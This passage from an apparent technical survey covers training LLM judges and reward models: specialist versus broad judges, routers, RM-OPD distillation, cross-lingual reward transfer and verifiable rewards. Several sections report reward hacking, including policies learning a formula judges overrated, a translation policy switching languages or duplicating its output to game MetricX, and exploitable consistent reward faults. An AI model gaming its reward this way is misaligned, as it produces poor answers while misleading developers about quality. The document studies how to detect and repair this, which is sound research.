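Mixing general instruction data into the training set prevented most of this damage. CompassJudger-2, trained on such a mixture, scored 74.5% on the instruction-following test. Removing the general data reduced its general abilities but hardly affected its judging accuracy. A team that checks only judging accuracy can therefore miss this loss.

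Adapters offer another form of protection because a team can switch the adapter off and get the original judge back. This is one reason Qian and colleagues used LoRA for JudgePanel. While the adapter is on, the judge may still be worse at everything else.

### Whether judges that reason have the same problem

Recent judges can still overfit to the format of one dataset. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51% to nearly 100% on held-out records. When the records were extended so that the task continued after the error, the fine-tuned judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while the original 8-billion-parameter model's fell by 4.5.

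Reinforcement learning with written reasoning seems to make judges more robust. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained two judges on about 33,500 yes-or-no questions about single images, one to answer directly and the other, by reinforcement learning, to reason first. They then tested both on pairs of images, a format neither had seen in training. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

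| Judge | Safety, single images | Safety, pairs | Match with text, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| Direct answers | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reasoning and reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The direct judge was better in the familiar format but fell far below the untrained model in the new one. The reasoning judge kept most of its ability. Because the judges differed in both reasoning and training method, the experiment cannot show which factor made the difference.

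Training judges to explain their verdicts does not by itself make them generalise beyond their training data. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges this way on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, mostly to maths problems, using three base models and three training methods. In 17 of 18 comparisons on maths, the judges were 2 to 10 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training set.

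The judges also became outdated. All nine maths judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer ones. Some of that drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But judges trained on the newer answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the same test, so the training data also mattered. Continuing to train an old judge on newer answers gave most of this improvement for two of the three base models. A team that replaces its chat model will therefore probably need to update its specialised judge.

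The damage from narrow training can be modest. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge on mathematics alone. Its average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.6% on code and fell from 59.9% to 56.3% on safety. Later reasoning judges still show the effect that Huang and colleagues described, but usually in a milder form.

### Three small specialists against one larger model

If specialists are better in their own domains, a team could train several and use each where it works best. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) tests this with TinyRM, a family of very small models that read text in both directions. The input is two answers followed by "The better option is choice" and a blank, which the model fills in. Pan trained specialists for chat, reasoning (maths and code) and safety, and one model on all the data. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

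| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 150 million parameters each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| One model for everything, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Specialists, 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| OpenAssistant reward model, 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

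The small specialists beat the larger combined model by almost 3 points on average. But together the three have 450 million parameters, slightly more than the combined model, and someone has to choose the right one for each prompt. Against a combined model of their own size, the specialists lead by almost 11 points. Part of that lead could come from tuning, because each specialist could use the settings that suited its domain. The reasoning specialists, for instance, used a variant of LoRA.

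In chat, by contrast, the larger specialist scored below the OpenAssistant model, which is about the same size, and 11 points below the 70-billion-parameter model. The reasoning specialist had slightly beaten the 70-billion-parameter model in its own domain. Pan suggests that large chat models benefit from having already learned from conversations. Training the chat specialist on conversations as well raised its accuracy to 83.9%, which supports this explanation. Chat also covers almost every subject, so narrow specialisation helps less there.

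The small models' scores are not strictly comparable with those in the last two rows, because TinyRM receives both answers together, while official RewardBench scoring has a classifier rate each one separately. Pan also tried merging the specialists by averaging their weights, but none of the merged models did well in every domain. DogeRM's success in merging a reward model with a maths model therefore does not mean that several finished specialists will merge well.

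### Sending each prompt to a specialist

A router is a model that selects the specialised judge for each prompt. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) built two early systems that use one, described in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*. RODOS has a separate reward model for each of five datasets, plus a router. ARLISS keeps one language model in memory, with a LoRA adapter for each dataset and another for routing. It runs more slowly than RODOS because it has to switch adapters for each prompt.

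| Arrangement | Total parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One larger model | 435 million | 69.7% |
| One smaller model | 185 million | 69.5% |
| RODOS, built from the smaller model | 1,110 million | 70.0% |
| ARLISS, built from the smaller model | 197 million | 69.8% |

Routing made almost no difference to average accuracy. Two of the five datasets could hardly have shown a difference, since every arrangement scored about 50% on one and over 99% on the other. ARLISS raised the smaller model's accuracy from 62.3% to 65.3% on a dataset of forum preferences, but lowered it from 73.1% to 71.5% on OpenAssistant conversations. The practical advantage of routing is that adding a domain requires training one new adapter and updating the router instead of retraining everything.

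A router should use the prompt to choose the specialist classifier, so that the same classifier scores every answer to that prompt. If it used the answers instead, an Egyptian Arabic answer and a Modern Standard Arabic answer to the same prompt might go to different classifiers, whose scores have no common scale.

Another kind of router uses the specialist's own confidence. In Huang and colleagues' CascadedEval, the fine-tuned judge assesses every case, and GPT-4 then reassesses the least confident half. The measure of doubt is entropy, averaged over the tokens that the judge writes:

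entropy = −(sum over possible tokens of: probability × ln(probability))

If the judge gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and it rises to 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5. The method also subtracts the original model's entropy to isolate the effect of fine-tuning, though this made little difference on average. Across four tests, the method raised JudgeLM's average from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have given about 74%. Like active learning, the method misses cases where the model is confidently wrong.

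*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts how reliable each of several judges will be on a given input and uses these predictions to form a jury. The predictions generally worked on data sources left out of training, but worked less well on one set of summaries.

### RM-OPD's single student with three teachers

RM-OPD uses specialists only during training and leaves the team with one judge. Su and colleagues designed it because judges that learn several domains together by reinforcement learning often do worse in each than specialists do. They give two reasons. The reward depends only on the final verdict, so it does not identify which part of the reasoning was wrong. The domains can also interfere with each other. When a judge learns maths and safety together, the effect of a small training step on maths is approximately:

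change in maths loss = −step size × (maths weight × |g|² + safety weight × g·h)

Here g and h are the gradients of the maths and safety losses, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If both gradients have length 1 and equal weight, and g·h is −0.3, learning safety cancels 30% of the progress in maths.

RM-OPD first trains three specialists separately, for mathematics, code and safety, from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Each writes judgments and earns a reward when the verdict is correct. The student then starts from the original model and writes eight judgments of each pair. The specialist for that pair's domain reads them and calculates how probable it would have found each token:

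signal = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.05, the signal is −2.08 and training makes the token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every step of its own reasoning, including mistakes the teacher would never have made.

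RM-OPD weights maths, code and safety equally, because maths judgments are long and made up 63% of the tokens, while safety judgments made up 15%. Without this weighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and stayed about the same on maths. RM-OPD also gives each teacher written criteria for its domain, which the student does not see. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points but made the student's judgments 26% longer, so they take more compute.

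The researchers trained on about 74,000 pairs, split almost equally between the domains, and tested on 16 sets of maths, code and safety pairs. The table gives average accuracy for two starting models.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Mixed training | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| RM-OPD | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 77.4% | 75.1% |

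RM-OPD beat mixed training by 4.0 and 3.3 points with the same data, but it used more computation because it trains four models instead of one. With the DeepSeek model, the student beat its teachers on average, mainly because it was better at safety.

Interference between domains may explain less of the gap than Su and colleagues suggest. In maths, the DeepSeek-based judge with mixed training averaged 81.8% and the specialist averaged 86.9%, but another judge they trained only on maths averaged 83.9%. Mixing domains cannot explain the 3-point difference between the two maths-only judges, so differences in training or chance must have contributed.

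Results were mixed on chat and creative writing, which none of the specialists had learned. On chat pairs from RM-Bench, RM-OPD scored 61.0%, the original model 59.4% and mixed training 58.1%. On creative writing, RM-OPD was 5.3 points better than mixed training at picking the best of several answers but 2.8 points worse on ordinary pairs. A team that needs a good chat judge would probably have to include chat data in training.

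Like RM-Distiller's divergence term, the signal requires the teachers' token probabilities and a shared vocabulary. Each specialist was trained on roughly 25,000 pairs, more than twice as many as even a large targeted dataset contains. Specialists trained on a few hundred examples might not learn enough to be useful teachers.

### Choosing an arrangement

A team can estimate whether a router is worthwhile by comparing the accuracy of the broad judge, the right specialist and the wrong one on the same type of prompt:

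required routing accuracy = (broad judge − wrong specialist) ÷ (right specialist − wrong specialist)

In the DeepSeek experiments, the safety specialist averaged 76.4% on safety pairs, the judge with mixed training 75.2%, and the judge trained only on maths 56.3%. If every misrouted safety pair went to the maths judge, a router would have to be right about 94% of the time to match the judge with mixed training. Even a perfect router would score only 76.4%, below the 78.6% of RM-OPD's student. For maths pairs, if the wrong specialist did no better than the untrained model (73.7%), a router that was right 61% of the time would match mixed training. In these experiments, routing therefore makes more sense for maths than for safety.

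One broad judge suits a project with many targets and little data for each, or with prompts that often combine several domains, such as a legal question about medical treatment. A multilingual judge such as mR3 also removes the need to identify the language of a mixed text. A broad judge can be about as accurate as specialists. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one reasoning judge for six image tasks averaged 79.7, compared with 79.9 for six separate ones. But a judge with a good average can still be weak in one domain. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the gap between judging maths and judging general tasks ranged from under 10 to nearly 40 points across families of small models.

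A broad judge with adapters is a good choice for a handful of clearly separate targets, each with enough labels to show a gain. Each adapter adds about 0.8% of the original weights, so 20 adapters would make the model only 16% larger, while 20 separate copies would need 20 times as many weights. When the router is unsure, the team can turn the adapters off to limit the harm of choosing the wrong one. All the adapters should use the same judging format, because Prometheus's results show that a judge can fail badly when the format changes.

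Separate specialists make most sense when there are only one or two targets and the application already determines which to use. For example, a hospital's internal assistant could send every prompt to a medical judge without a router. Small specialists also suit teams that must score millions of answers. A language that the main base model handles badly may need a specialist built on a different model, because training an adapter on a few thousand labels is unlikely to teach the main model the language.

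## Training a language model against a transferred or adapted reward

A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still be unsafe to train against. Training shifts the policy toward answers that earn more reward, so a fault too rare to affect the reward model's test score can come to dominate the policy's output.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it gives an extra point to any answer containing a certain stock phrase. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains the phrase, about two in every 1,000 test pairs will include it, so the fault costs at most about 0.2 points of pairwise accuracy. But reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting has a known ideal solution:

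new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, one extra point multiplies an answer's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000. Answers with the phrase would grow from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 96%. Training usually stops short of this solution, but it moves towards it.

Random errors are harder for the policy to exploit than consistent ones. A reward model with modest accuracy can therefore be a better training signal than a highly accurate one whose errors are consistent. Even when training goes well, a large lead in reward model accuracy can produce only a small lead in the policies' win rates, as it did for RM-Distiller.

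### Judges with similar test scores and different effects

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the true standard and fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges wrote only a score, while others reasoned first. After fine-tuning, the two kinds were much closer in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 test examples. The researchers then used the judges to train three small chat models by reinforcement learning.

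Policies trained with the score-only judges earned higher and higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. This happened even with a 14-billion-parameter judge. In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B gave high scores to a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned. Giving the score-only judges written criteria did not solve the problem.

However, the high ratings were misleading, because policies trained with the reasoning judges had learned a formula that judges rated highly even though the answers did not fulfil the request. One 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 was not used in training, so a second judge is not enough to catch reward hacking, though reading a few dozen answers would have revealed it.

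Written reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either, since Raychev and colleagues mostly got better policies from judges that did not reason.

### Using a reward model from another language

*Reuse Your Rewards*, by researchers at MIT and Google DeepMind, first showed that a reward model trained in one language can align a policy in another. The main task was summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The researchers trained one reward model per language on about 7,700 to 14,000 human ratings, close to the size of a large targeted dataset. They then used each reward model to align a policy in each language, with both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

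For English and Spanish, fluent speakers compared the resulting summaries with those of the same policy before alignment. The table shows how often they preferred the aligned version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-N | English, reinforcement learning | Spanish, best-of-N | Spanish, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
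| English | 60.9% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 65.9% |
| Spanish | 62.6% | 58.7% | 69.0% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 51.9% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Turkish | 61.8% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 64.9% |
| Vietnamese | 52.3% | 66.2% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

With reinforcement learning, four of the five foreign reward models did better than the native one in both languages. But each result comes from 250 comparisons and has a sampling error of about 3 points, so even the largest lead (66.2% against 61.4%) could easily be chance. The human ratings show that foreign reward models worked about as well as native ones, but don't show that they worked better.

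A larger evaluation, with the language model PaLM-2-L as the judge, also found that reward models from another language did about as well on average as those in the policy's own language. With best-of-64 selection, the average win rate was 58.8% for the 30 combinations in which the reward model and policy had different languages, and 58.7% for the six in which they had the same language. Reward models trained on translated ratings did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

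Results were less consistent for dialogue, which the researchers tested in English, Spanish and Russian. In human comparisons, the Spanish reward model did better than the English one at choosing English replies (71.4% against 67.6%). The English reward model barely helped in Spanish (52.0%, against 56.4% for the Spanish one).

The researchers suggest that a reward model trained in another language can outperform one trained in the policy's own language because its faults are harder to exploit. A Spanish reward model may have learned to favour certain Spanish words that happened to appear in highly rated summaries, and a Spanish policy can learn to use those words. A Turkish reward model could not have learned this preference from its ratings. To test the idea, the researchers predicted each reward model's scores using only the words in a summary. The words explained 65% of the variation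 when the reward model scored summaries in its own language and 63% when it scored summaries in another, which only slightly supports the idea.

The amount of data could explain part of the pattern. The English reward model was trained on at least 60% more ratings than any of the others, and with best-of-64 selection it beat the native reward model in all five other languages by 3.7 to 7.1 points, as judged by PaLM-2-L. But the amount of data cannot explain the Vietnamese reward model's success in reinforcement learning, because that model was trained on only 7,844 ratings.

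The results from the Vietnamese reward model also depended heavily on how it was used. Using it to select the best of 64 German summaries gave a win rate of only 46.5% as judged by PaLM-2-L, so the selection did slight harm, but training the German policy on the same reward by reinforcement learning gave a win rate of 63.9%. Perhaps a rough reward is accurate enough to teach a policy general habits over thousands of examples, but not to choose among 64 similar summaries.

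A reward model's accuracy on human ratings barely predicted the win rate of the policy it produced. For each language, the researchers ranked the reward models once by accuracy and once by win rate. The two rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy only about 55% of the time. All six languages have plenty of text, and the researchers warn that reward models from lower-resource languages might transfer differently.

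### What mR3 added

Anugraha and colleagues later used a multilingual judge to train a much stronger policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained one copy by DPO on preferences from the 14-billion-parameter mR3 judge, and another with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, a larger judge trained on human preferences in 13 languages. The table compares the judges' accuracy and the policies' results.

| Measure | Before DPO | mR3, 14B | Nemotron, 49B |
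|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on M-RewardBench | – | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Judge's accuracy on MM-Eval | – | 86.1% | 76.3% |
| Judge's accuracy on *IndoPref* | – | 74.1% | 68.4% |
| Policy's chat win rate, 23 languages | 39.1% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Policy's chat win rate, English | 49.1% | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Policy's accuracy on general knowledge, 44 languages | 65.0% | 68.8% | 66.1% |
| Policy's accuracy on competition maths, 55 languages | 60.8% | 65.9% | 63.4% |

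Both judges improved the policy. mR3 was more accurate than the other judge on both MM-Eval and *IndoPref*, but training against it produced a slightly weaker chat model. However, the model trained against mR3 was better at knowledge and maths, possibly because mR3's own training data included many knowledge and maths questions with correct answers. If so, a judge's accuracy is a better guide when the test resembles the intended use, and an average over several benchmarks can hide the most relevant result.

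One comparison between two judges is not enough to answer the question. The 1.8-point difference in chat is larger than the sampling error from the choice of questions, but a second training run might have changed it. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the competing answers and judged the comparisons, and its own answer always came first, so the win rates depend on its preferences and its bias towards the first answer.

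The experiment also left little room for reward hacking because training was off-policy, meaning that the preference labels did not cover new answers the policy generated as it changed. The policy could learn a judge's errors from the labels, but it could not keep generating answers until the judge overrated one. A judge that works well for DPO could therefore still fail as a reward in reinforcement learning.

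### Reward hacking in translation

In translation, a policy learned to exploit such a fault almost completely. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to improve translation between many languages, including low-resource ones, without any translated text. It used MetricX, a learned measure of translation quality, as the reward. MetricX can score a translation using only the source sentence, so training required only untranslated sentences in the source languages.

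MetricX scores depend little on which language a translation is in. An English sentence translated into fluent Korean can score well even when the model was told to translate it into Chinese. Training an 8-billion-parameter LLaMAX model with MetricX as the only reward increased how often it used the wrong language from 8% to 92%. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice, because MetricX scored the second copy as if it were a professional reference that matched the first.

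The researchers repaired the reward with two further checks. A language identification program gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum reward. Otherwise, the reward is:

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment

MetricX scores run from −25 to 0. Word alignment matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. The alignment score uses the F1 formula to combine the share of the translation's words that have a match with the share of the source's words that have one. If 18 words in a 20-word source sentence match 18 words in the translation, a 20-word translation scores 0.9. Adding ten unmatched words to that translation reduces the score to 0.72, which lowers its reward by 3.6 points.

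The table shows the effect of each check. SpBLEU measures overlap with a human translation. xCOMET is another learned measure, and here it gives text in the wrong language the minimum score. Both columns cover translation from a set of widely used languages and Swahili.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
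| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

In the third row, with only the language check, xCOMET rose by 5 points while spBLEU fell below its starting level, so anyone who relied on learned measures would have been misled. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in spBLEU to translations with added material. However, the translations were slightly shorter on average than the original model's, so length alone does not explain the fall. With both checks, the average length was close to the 62 tokens of the human translations. People preferred the final model's translations to the original's in 51% of cases from English to Kannada and rated them equal in 39%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%.

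Training could similarly push a chat model to change language, because some reward models score equally bad answers higher in some languages than in others. A language check is an easy precaution. But Liu and colleagues' repair works because they knew what had gone wrong, and they had to tune its strength, since raising the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25 made the results worse on all three of their quality measures. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict which known flaws in a judge a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before training.

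### Preference training that changed almost nothing

Preference training can also fail because the policy learns nothing. In *RightNow-Arabic-0.5B-Turbo*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) used DPO to train a 518-million-parameter Arabic model on 6,750 preference pairs, which they describe as machine-translated from English. At the end of training, the model's implicit reward ranked the chosen answer higher in 48% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

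The loss barely changed during training, which shows that this was not reward hacking. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the implicit rewards, which are all zero before training. Each chosen answer therefore starts with a 0.5 probability of being preferred to the rejected one, and the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693. After two passes through the data, the loss was 0.691, and the average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers was −0.0007. With β at 0.1, training had changed the typical relative probability of the two answers by less than 1%.

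Jaber and Jaber blame noise in the translated preferences and the small size of the model, but they tested neither explanation. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, may also have been too low. Its peak was a fortieth of the one they had used to train the model on example answers. Noisy labels make it hard for a model to generalise to new pairs, but it can usually memorise part of a small noisy dataset, which would have lowered the training loss. Repeating the run with a higher learning rate would test this and take little compute. Until someone does so, the result is weak evidence against translated preferences or small Arabic datasets.

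### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check each answer instead of a learned reward. *Jais 3* (2026) uses only such rewards in the reinforcement learning of its Arabic-centred models, which have 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The data for this stage cover maths, code, following precise instructions, grammatical analysis, and adding the vowel marks that everyday Arabic writing omits.

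Vowel marking and grammatical analysis show that program-checked rewards can be used beyond maths and code. For vowel marks, the program compares the policy's marks with those in fully marked texts, such as the Qur'an and classical works. It gives partial credit for correct letters and words, and separate credit for word endings, which depend on grammar. For grammatical analysis, it compares the policy's answer for each word's role and case with published analyses and school examination keys.

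Policies can exploit these rewards as well. A one-word answer satisfies an instruction to use no commas, so the reward for following instructions includes penalties:

reward = share of instructions followed − 0.4 × repetition − 0.3 × too short − 0.1 × too long − 0.2 × wrong script

Each penalty ranges from 0 to 1. An answer that follows four of five instructions but has a repetition penalty of 0.5 gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Severe faults also limit the total, so an answer that follows every instruction but is less than a third of the minimum length can get at most 0.2.

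Translation can also break automated checks. After the developers translated English prompts into Arabic, some checks still required the English keyword, so a correct Arabic answer would have failed. They removed the prompts whose checks they could not fix.

Reinforcement learning raised Arabic instruction-following scores by an average of 7.0 points across the six models, and by 16.4 points for the smallest. Scores on the two language tasks rose by 5.4 to 9.1 points. The largest model improved from 83.7% to about 94% on one of the instruction tests, but this test uses the same checking programs as the training, with different prompts. The improvement shows that the model learned to satisfy these kinds of instruction, but doesn't show whether its answers became more useful.

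### Rewarding the language of reasoning

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava et al., 2026) compares "native" and "English" rewards, but neither comes from a reward model trained in that language. A program checks the answer to a puzzle or maths problem, and a correct answer earns 1 point. A correct answer can also earn 0.5 for following the required format and 0.5 for reasoning in the right language, which is the prompt's language in the native condition and English in the English condition. The study therefore shows how the language of training and reasoning affects a policy, but not how well learned rewards transfer.

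The researchers trained nine models on prompts in 11 languages, mostly one language at a time. Rewarding reasoning in English gave better results than rewarding reasoning in the target language, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German. The researchers tested the target-language reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's original reasoning was in that language, because a reward can only reinforce behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. Similarly, a good Amharic reward model would do little to improve a policy that never writes good Amharic.

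Much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others. Training on Spanish problems helped with French ones almost as much as training on French did. Swahili benefited less from other languages. Accuracy on Swahili problems rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili, but by only 20.5 points after training in Telugu, the next best choice.

Some models also lost abilities. After training in a single language, Qwen3-8B was on average 0.9 points better at easy maths in that language but 14.1 points worse at hard maths, and 18.1 points worse at hard maths in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly prevented this. The program had rewarded only correct answers, so the cause was forgetting rather than an error in the reward. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once, and a penalty for drifting, which they did not use, might have reduced the losses. Even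 so, a team that trains a policy on Swahili should also test it on harder tasks and in other languages.

### Tasks that still need a learned reward

Many of the instruction prompts in *Jais 3* add a condition that a program can check to an open request about food, religion or finance. The program can confirm that a recipe ends with the required word, but not that the recipe is usable. Nor can it judge whether medical advice is clear and suitably cautious, whether a story fits the customs of a Luo village, or whether a reply in Egyptian Arabic sounds natural. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that every reward for such tasks is only a proxy for quality, which makes reward hacking more likely.

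A program may still be able to check part of an open-ended answer. A team training a medical assistant in Amharic could have a program reject answers that are in the wrong language or give a dose above a listed maximum, and use the learned reward to rank the rest. The policy could then gain nothing from those two faults, but it could still exploit any other flaws in the learned reward. Amharic-speaking clinicians would need to read samples throughout training, especially the highest-reward answers, where a flaw in the reward is most likely to show.
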